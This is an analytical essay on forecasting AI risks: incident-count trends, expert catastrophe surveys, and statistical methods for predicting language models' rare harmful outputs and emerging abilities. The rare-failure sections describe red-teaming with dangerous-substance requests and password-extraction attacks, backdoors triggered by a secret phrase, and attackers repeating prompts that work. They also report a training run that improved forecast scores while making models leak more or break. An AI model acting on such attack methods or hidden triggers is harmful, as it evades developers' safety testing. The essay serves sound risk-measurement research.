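ln(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021).

The expected count grows by a constant percentage each year, but the last term lets that percentage change in 2021, when the recorded numbers began to climb. The full model also gives recent years more weight. Its 90% interval for 2030 is 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, which the team describes as a 6- to 11-fold rise.

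The team backtested the model by fitting it to data from before 2022 and predicting 2022, then repeated this for 2023 and 2024. They compared it with a rule that scales up the average of the previous three years by recent growth. The rule's error for 2022 is calculated here from its reported average.

| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
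| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model did worse in two of the three years but better on average because of 2024. Its mean advantage is 10.7 incidents, with a standard error of about 16.7, so a comparative test of the kind proposed for banks would be inconclusive.

The rule was also easy to beat. When a count grows by 50% a year, a three-year average scaled up by one year's growth underestimates the next year's count by about 30%. A forecaster who expected 2023's growth rate to continue would have predicted 227 incidents for 2024. That forecast would have been off by 12, nearly as accurate as the model's, which was off by 11.

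The model also benefited somewhat from hindsight. The team put the break in 2021 after seeing that incidents had risen since then, which nobody forecasting 2022 could have known. The model was also trained on the totals as they stood in 2025, which included incidents that contributors added years late. A fairer test could use the weekly snapshots that the database has kept since March 2021.

The team also adjusted the width of the intervals until they contained the right number of test results. With the width setting near 0.60, the 90% intervals missed 2023, and at 0.686 they contained all three years. The team calls the intervals well calibrated, but this test can't show that, because the team chose the width to pass it. Even without tuning, three successes would be weak evidence, since intervals that are right only 60% of the time would contain all three results 22% of the time. The team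 could have tuned the width on 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 2024, though that would leave a single test year.

None of the three tests checks forecasts more than a year ahead, but the headline figure is for 2030. To fall within the 2030 interval, incidents would have to grow by an average of 33% to 53% a year for five years from the model's 2025 median of 302. Incidents might well level off, as the team acknowledges, but the model does not allow for that.

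### Counts published since

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, so the model's median was 60 too low. Part of the gap comes from a difference in the data, because the same report gives 233 incidents for 2024, where the team had 215. Reducing the 2025 figure in proportion gives about 334, which would make the forecast about 10% too low. It was also hardly a forecast of the future, because the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October 2025, as Booth (2026) reported in TIME.

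The headline 6- to 11-fold rise is measured from a base of 215 incidents. Measured from the higher count of 362, the same predicted range for 2030 is a 3.5- to 7-fold rise. A grader should therefore score the predicted number of incidents and ignore the multiple.

The model's median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 new entries from May to July, up from Atherton's earlier count of 108 for November to January. Between the start of February and 19 September, the database's numbering advanced by 336, a pace of about 530 a year. Because the database numbers incidents by when they were entered, that pace includes older cases like the one in Kansas. If more than about 18% of the new entries concern earlier years, the pace for 2026 itself is below 438, though late additions would raise it.

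### Scenarios without probabilities

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projected the OECD monitor's monthly count of incidents and hazards to 2030. It used exponential smoothing, which updates a running estimate by moving it part of the way towards each new observation. In the worst case, AI adoption goes unchecked and the count passes 2,500 a month. In the average case, it reaches about 1,000. In the best case, strong regulation brings it down after 2025, possibly below its level at the time of the projection.

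Almost any result would fit one of Cebrian and colleagues' scenarios. The scenarios have no probabilities, so a grader has to assign them to compute a score, and the score depends on which ones she picks. Suppose she represents the scenarios by 300, 1,000 and 2,500 incidents a month, and the actual number is 1,000. With equal weights, the CRPS is 244. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, it is 547, more than twice as bad for the same scenarios. She could instead grade only the scenario whose condition came true, but someone would have to judge whether regulation was "strong".

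It is unclear which scenario is most accurate so far. Cebrian and colleagues found a peak of 844 a month in early 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives 435 a month for the start of 2026, which would fit the best case, but that figure may leave out hazards. The OECD's page showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, roughly 5,100 more than in spring, or around 750 a month, which is much closer to the average case.

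### Two forecasts that will resolve

LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 includes a forecast that can be checked against reported financial losses instead of news coverage. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert predicted that Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI published its 2025 figure in April 2026, so the 2026 figure should appear around April 2027. But nobody will know which forecast to grade until the end of 2030. If the survey had also asked for an unconditional forecast, that one could be graded in 2027.

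Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and the same growth rate would give a baseline of about $26.4 billion for 2026. A result near that baseline would favour the slow-progress forecast, but it would be weak evidence about AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that complaints linked to AI accounted for $893 million of the 2025 losses. This is probably too low, since many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI, but the $6 billion difference between LEAP's two forecasts is almost seven times as large.

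The total depends on reporting, too. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is based on about a million complaints from victims, and a campaign encouraging victims to report would raise the reported losses even if there were no new crime. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) concludes that no single source is likely to cover all of cybercrime. Still, the FBI has published comparable totals for 25 years, which makes its total a much better forecasting target than a count of news stories.

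The survey also asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. This question can resolve Yes on any day but can't resolve No until 2051. If the event happens, the Brier scores of these forecasts will be 0.14, 0.09 and 0.42. If it doesn't, they will be 0.38, 0.49 and 0.12, so the public's forecast can't score best until 2051.

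Experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031, so an earlier check is possible. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance by then for experts and about 18% for superforecasters. If no such event is recorded by the end of 2031, an expert's 62% forecast would fall only to about 55%.

### What happened in autumn 2026

Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the trend breaks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. A Poisson model fitted to the spring would have predicted at most about 100 reports in 16 days, with a standard deviation of about 10. Exponential smoothing would also have adjusted slowly. If October continued at the same pace, it would end with about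 1,600 reports, but a forecast that moved 30% of the way towards each new monthly count would predict only about 620 for November. A forecaster can prepare for this only by giving some probability to a sudden change, which makes her intervals look too wide in ordinary months.

The break does not appear in every record. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of AI-assisted attacks, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. That is a pace of about 200 a year, so annual growth has slowed from about threefold to about 2.5-fold. The website may not yet include many autumn attacks, and it covers only attacks that someone has written up and linked to AI. Observers suspect AI was used in many of the Japanese breaches, but a regulator counts breaches whether or not AI was used.

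A single large theft can change which forecast looks accurate. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). That is slightly more than the gap between LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts. If losses would otherwise have been $25 billion and the FBI includes the theft in its total, the result will be $31.3 billion, and a forecast that assumed rapid AI progress will look almost perfect because of this one theft. An organiser could reduce this risk by also asking forecasters to predict the total without its largest loss.

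Whether AI caused the theft is disputed. The hackers hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the other steps needed no AI. The theft would meet the AI Incident Database's definition, under which an AI system only has to be implicated. A stricter rule might count the theft only if it would have failed without the AI tool, which investigators may never be able to establish. The same dispute will arise over LEAP's question about an AI-driven disaster if a similar attack ever causes $100 billion in damage.

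## Can tests of a model forecast its later abilities and rare failures?

A developer can check forecasts of a single model's behaviour thousands of times a day, while forecasts of yearly incidents can be checked only once a year. She can run the model on 100,000 inputs, use the results from a random 1,000 to forecast the worst result among the rest, and check the forecast immediately. She can then repeat this with another random 1,000. No other area of AI risk allows so many backtests of tail forecasts. These forecasts predict what the same model will do when it gets far more inputs than its developer could test, rather than what will happen at a later date.

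### From a thousand inputs to a million

Most safety tests record only whether the model failed on each input. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each input's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A model that refuses a request a hundred times may still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying, and these small probabilities contain information even when the test produces no failures.

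They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line once the scores are high enough:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One input in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for n inputs is

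Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the matching probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 inputs, and on the fitted line one input in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. For a million inputs, ln n is 13.82, so Q is −1.00 and p is 6.5%. A quicker way to get this answer is to divide −ln p by 1.5 for each tenfold increase in inputs, which holds for this line.

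| Inputs | −ln p | Forecast for the worst input |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 6.5% |

The total risk is much higher than the risk from the worst input, because many other inputs are nearly as bad. If the model answers each of the million inputs once, the line implies roughly a 70% chance of at least one harmful answer.

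Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope, which could easily be a third too high or too low. The divisor would then be about 1.3 or 1.7 instead of 1.5, and the forecast for the worst of a million inputs would be 1.5% or 15%.

### How large the errors were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using requests for instructions involving 10 dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each chemical or agent. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. Their baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a curve to all the test scores instead of only the top ten.

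The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method would then be fairly accurate most of the time but sometimes very inaccurate. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio could still be a small absolute error.

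Forecast accuracy depends heavily on the size of the test. With 100 requests, forecasts for 10,000 were no better than the baseline's, with an error of 2.15 against 2.10. With 1,000 requests, the error fell to 1.29, while the baseline's was 2.03. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they mostly erred high, which is the safer direction. Jones and colleagues compare the 34% with the 50% expected of an unbiased method, but this comparison understates the bias. Each of n inputs has a one in n chance of exceeding the true Q(n), so at least one does about 63% of the time. Even a forecast of exactly Q(n) would therefore be too low that often.

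In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key information. The method's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for a no-change baseline that used the worst probability in the test as its forecast. When the worst probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. However, as in the forecaster's dilemma, a method that always predicted a crossing would score 100% on this measure.

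The method also helped choose between two models for generating attacks, one better and one cheaper. It picked the more effective option for a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

All these forecasts are single numbers. If they came with upper bounds, an examiner could count how often results exceeded those bounds over thousands of random splits. But the splits would reuse the same 19 substances and four models, so they would provide much less evidence than thousands of independent tests.

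### Kinds of input that the test lacks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast's error into three main parts, including noise and curvature. The noise comes from the few top scores, and its distribution differs between models only in scale. With ten scores and the usual way of placing them on the graph, the noise raises forecasts on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. Curvature makes the line overshoot the highest scores if they level off and fall short if they accelerate.

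The third part arises when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose that one input in 20,000 is a request written in an unusual code, and the model complies with half of these. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 95% chance of containing none. A deployment of a million contains about 50, which produce about 25 harmful answers. The line in the worked example above implied only about one. Fitting a better curve to the same points wouldn't help, because they all come from ordinary inputs, whose scores may be unrelated to how the model handles the code.

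Forecasts can be far too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They tested 11 open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with each model's worst underestimate, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

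Those factors overstate the typical error, because they come from the worst size for each model and from tests of only 44 prompts. In a separate analysis of one of the smallest models, forecasts of a similar score were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts but too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000. Still, the contrast with the earlier results is worrying. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for a substance from one set of instructions, so the requests were probably more alike than real users' requests are.

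### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test and a large stand-in for deployment, measure the line's error on the highest scores in the stand-in, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

They tried this in two artificial settings. In the password game, a small language model has to keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. In the gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal, and a few rare layouts are full of traps. The table shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords or layouts. Calibration here means correcting the forecasts with a formula fitted to past errors.

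| Approach | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | Below 6 | 15 |
| The same, with calibration | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training for forecastability | About 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | About 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold difference in squared error is about an 8-fold difference in the error itself. In the gridworld, training for forecastability had no advantage until the researchers added calibration.

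A model can be easy to forecast and still be unsafe. A model that revealed its password to everyone would be perfectly forecastable, and one larger model had a small forecast error before training partly because it leaked so often. Training can also improve the forecast by making leaks more likely. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore normally block any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk score. With this restriction, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

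The score in the password game covers only the first word or word fragment of the answer, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the answer instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each of several versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 answers, and the trained version leaked it in none.

In another set of runs, training wrecked the models while appearing to greatly improve the forecasts on the toxic prompts. Most of the replies that the researchers inspected consisted of asterisks. The check meant to preserve normal behaviour had been applied to the wrong part of the output. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A gentler method left the models working normally and reduced the squared error by factors of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

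Attacks that nobody included in the training are a harder problem. The researchers tested new passwords and layouts, but only with the kinds of attack and trap used in training. A developer who trained on all the known attacks could get a straight tail that did not help predict failures under a new one. An outside examiner should therefore keep some kinds of input and some scoring methods secret from the developer.

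### Searching for failures

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures common enough to count. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution q that favours failures, then gives each failure less weight to undo the alteration. If p(x) is now the normal probability of input x, the failure rate is

the average over inputs from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the model fails on x, 0 if not).

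Suppose the altered distribution makes every dangerous input 10,000 times as common as usual. If 100 of 10,000 sampled inputs cause a failure, the estimated failure rate under the usual distribution is 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of inputs to estimate this rate.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the idea on very small language models with one, two or four layers. As a stand-in for a failure, they used a harmless event: the model choosing a particular next word or word fragment that had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, then limited each method to about 65,000.

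On the four-layer model, the better of two importance sampling methods was typically off by a factor of about 5. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity, without looking for failures, was off by a factor of 9, and the best constant guess by a factor of 14. These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because many raw estimates were exactly zero and Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to known answers, which a developer facing a real danger wouldn't have.

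Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without that adjustment. They also found that the ranking depends on how heavily the score penalises underestimates. Wu and Hilton's main score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Under this kind of score, the older extrapolation method does well because it usually overestimates. When the penalties are roughly equal, Parulekar and Liu's new method matches or beats it. The new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, so a one-in-a-million event might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance.

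Nobody appears to have compared importance sampling with the method of Jones and colleagues on the same task, and their errors aren't comparable because the two methods estimate different things. In principle, importance sampling is better when the tester can find failures and knows how likely each input is, but neither condition is easy to meet with real users. Importance sampling also requires causing many failures on purpose, which could be dangerous if the model can act in the world. And it doesn't work if the search misses the failures. If a model misbehaves only after one secret phrase, the search will probably never find the phrase, and extrapolating a line from ordinary scores won't reveal the misbehavior either.

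### Forecasting when an ability appears

Some abilities appear suddenly during training, while the model's average error declines smoothly. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when one of these abilities, called induction, would appear. A model with this ability can continue a repeated pattern. For example, if an unfamiliar name appeared earlier in a text, the model can complete it from its first syllable.

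Researchers already knew that a simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous word, forms before induction. Howe trained 30 two-layer models with the same settings but different random starting points. They acquired induction after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The simpler mechanism crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the models crossed it in almost the same order as they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the model's average error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

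To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction. Ten learned from data without repetition, and none set off the alarm. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous word is useful even without induction. In that language, all 10 models that could not acquire induction set off the alarm. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying behaviour, gave no false alarms there. Across all 33 models that could not acquire induction, Howe reports no false alarms from the appropriate rule. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, and the rate could be higher on data that might cause false alarms in a different way.

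The blind checks were stricter than most of the backtests described so far. Howe published the forecasting rule and the pass mark before training the new models, then scored them once. The forecast intervals were 300 steps wide and meant to contain the result 90% of the time. They did so for 10 of 10 models with a new design and 9 of 10 trained on a new language. Intervals that contain the result only 80% of the time would do at least this well about 7% of the time, so the evidence for good calibration is fairly strong but not conclusive.

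Howe then halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the delay more than doubled, so the fixed delay of 975 steps no longer held. After looking at 80 models, Howe proposed that the alarm comes about 84% of the way through the steps needed to reach the ability. A new interval based on this proportion was right for all five new models, but it is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,000, it would put the ability between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

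This may not generalize well to frontier models, as Howe largely acknowledges. Induction is a simple ability with a known precursor, while nobody knows of a comparable precursor for planning a cyberattack or helping to make a pathogen. A frontier developer also trains one very expensive model at a time and can't calibrate a rule on 30 copies. In three families of public models, the mechanism came before the ability, but the five sets of models that Howe examined in one family all acquired the ability at the same point in training, so they can't show whether the rule predicts differences between training runs. Howe's most useful idea is to train models that cannot acquire an ability and count false alarms on them. A developer could do this at moderate scale by removing the relevant data.

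### What real deployment would change

The tests by Jones and colleagues assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as test inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption in the password game by drawing the test set only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment set from the others, and the squared error before training rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be nearly identical by standard measures of overall difference and still differ by any amount in the scores that determine the worst case, so a developer can't rule out this problem by checking that test prompts look like typical user prompts.

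A developer can add a safety margin if they can set an upper limit on how much deployment will differ from the test. If high-scoring inputs are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can make the forecast for ten times as many inputs. In the worked example, that raises the forecast for the worst of a million inputs from 6.5% to 16%. But the developer must justify the limit, and a new kind of attack could exceed any limit based on past use.

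People who misuse models also adapt. The forecast of total risk assumes one answer per input, but an attacker who finds a request that works 6.5% of the time can send it 50 times and have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also modify or share requests that work, which makes the most dangerous inputs more common. Jones and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would catch gradual changes in use but might be too late for a sudden one.

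The scale is also far beyond what anyone has tested. The backtests by Jones and colleagues cover increases of up to about a thousandfold, and they expect that reaching billions of inputs would take only slightly more extrapolation. The line on the graph would need to extend only slightly further, but a kind of request that makes up one in 100 million inputs will almost never appear in a pool of 100,000, so no backtest on such a pool can show how accurate the forecast would be once such requests appear.

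## Can forecasts of catastrophe be tested before one happens?

A developer can check a forecast of a model's rare failures against thousands of inputs, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe cannot be checked this way because none has happened. Governments and companies still have to decide how seriously to take these forecasts, so researchers have looked for indirect tests that give results sooner.

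### What forecasters currently expect

In May and June 2026, LEAP surveyed experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population (today, over 800 million people) within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

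| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to reach this size, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1% (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

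Some forecasts are much higher, but they often cover smaller events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that an MIT panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risk categories more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so its estimates don't necessarily contradict LEAP's 1%.

### Why waiting doesn't work

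Imagine that two forecasters gave a 0.08% and a 1% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, and that we considered them equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe occurred by then, the odds would shift only to about 50.2 to 49.8 in favor of the lower forecast. LEAP's two forecasts don't compete in this way, because each applies to a different scenario.

Extinction forecasts are also hard to test because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Any extinction question that gets scored must resolve No, so a forecast of 0% always gets a perfect score, which gives forecasters a reason to understate the risk. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an employee for the probability that her firm will go bankrupt, when a bankrupt firm couldn't pay her for a correct answer.

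The same reasoning applies in a weaker form to catastrophes that leave survivors. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is q and reports p, and she cares about her score only w times as much after a catastrophe as she would otherwise. Her expected Brier penalty, weighted by how much she cares, is

wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If a forecaster believes the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and would care half as much about her reward after one, she does best by reporting 5.3%. If she wouldn't care at all, she does best by reporting 0%. A proper scoring rule therefore stops encouraging honest forecasts when the event would reduce the value of the reward.

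### Track records on shorter questions

Another approach is to find out who forecasts well on questions that resolve quickly and then trust those people about catastrophe. The 2022 tournament made it possible to check whether this would favour high or low estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the long-term risks they had stated. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

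The tournament is therefore not evidence that good forecasters worry more about catastrophe, or that they worry less. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions. To test that, we would have to compare accuracy on short-run questions with accuracy on long-run ones, which have no outcomes yet. The institute instead compared accuracy with beliefs, and people of equal skill can hold very different beliefs about the year 2100.

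The correlation might also be near zero because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Random error in a measurement shrinks its correlation with other variables. If only a tenth of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13, which wouldn't be statistically significant even with all 169 participants. A weak measurement is quite plausible, because the tournament's groups hardly differed in average accuracy and many of the questions had little to do with AI.

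More questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a test of forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a Yes would give them log scores of 4.6 and 2.4, where lower is better. The experts would have forecast the speed of AI progress much better, but they could still be wrong about whether that progress will be deadly.

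### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort on questions that may never resolve. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster estimates the probability of the event and earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and answer sincerely, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth.

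Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with one another doesn't guarantee careful forecasts. Suppose three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all give the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Karger and colleagues show that the group won't settle on 0 or 100 million if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and if they all expect serious modelling to lead to the same answer. This is why they recommend recruiting people with strong records and a reputation to protect.

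They tested the idea in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about quantities such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures on 30 June. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. A second competed to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a third entered a random prize draw. The table shows each group's typical squared error, rescaled so that the random-draw group averages 0. Lower scores are better.

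| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the median forecasts, the matching group, which predicted other people's forecasts, did as well as the accuracy group, which predicted the outcomes (p = 0.40), and both did better than the random-draw group. On the five percentiles, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03), but the measure is flawed. It uses the squared difference between each percentile and the outcome, which is smallest on average when a forecaster gives the mean for all five, so it favors ranges that are too narrow. The matching group's typical range was wider on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so it may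 have scored worse only because it expressed more uncertainty.

The bigger difficulty is applying the result to catastrophe. The method proposes that participants predict a second group like their own, but Lehmann points out that they instead predicted superforecasters, whom they could expect to be close to the truth. Those superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes that would be known within a month. Two teams forecasting extinction could be scored only against each other. Lehmann also describes an experiment with a related method, in which participants who played repeatedly soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people who received a flat fee. That game made cheating unusually easy and honesty required no effort, so the experiment is stronger evidence against badly designed payments than against reciprocal scoring.

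Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can reward a shared mistake, even when the teams are honest. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died that year by late September. A forecaster who predicted the higher toll would have earned less than one who repeated the common view. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

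Private knowledge raises the same issue. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important paper has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the paper, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the team's median forecast changes only if whoever finds the paper convinces many of the others. That is least likely for the unfamiliar arguments that matter most in a debate about AI.

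The COVID-19 exercise based payments on squared distance, which, like the Brier score, hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. An organiser who cares about tenfold differences between small risks would have to measure distance on a logarithmic scale.

The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. One interpretation is that people who understand both sides' arguments end up less worried.

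I doubt this is strong evidence, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median forecast is 1% and everyone guesses that it is halfway between 1% and their own forecast. Someone who believes 0.1% will guess 0.55% and be off by less than half a percentage point, while someone who believes 30% will guess 15.5% and be off by 14.5 points. The second person looks much worse at predicting others' views, even if 30% is the right answer.

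### Warning events

Forecasters can also say in advance which earlier events would change their minds. In a conditional tree, each branch is an event that may or may not happen, and forecasters estimate the final outcome's probability in either case. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would raise or lower their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how each result would affect their forecasts.

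They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her belief. An event that would terrify her but almost certainly won't happen therefore has a low value. One way to calculate this uses the Brier score. Let U be the final outcome and C the warning event. Before learning anything, her expected Brier score is P(U)(1 − P(U)). Learning whether C happens is expected to improve it by

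P(C) × [P(U|C) − P(U)]² + P(not C) × [P(U|not C) − P(U)]².

Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 2%, gives a warning event a 10% chance, and would raise her extinction forecast to 8% if the event happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to 1.33% if the event doesn't happen. Learning whether it happens would reduce her expected Brier score by 0.0004, about 2% of its initial value of 0.0196. An event with a 0.1% chance that would raise her forecast to 50% would reduce the expected score by only about 1.2%, although it would change her forecast far more if it happened.

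The table lists the five highest-scoring questions in the study. For each question, it gives McCaslin and colleagues' estimate of the average share of the superforecasters' uncertainty that the answer would resolve.

| Warning event | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI takes over administrative decisions and deprives many people of basic freedoms (by 2030) | 3.55% |
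| Deep learning reaches a set level of revenue (by 2030) | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible (by 2030) | 1.37% |

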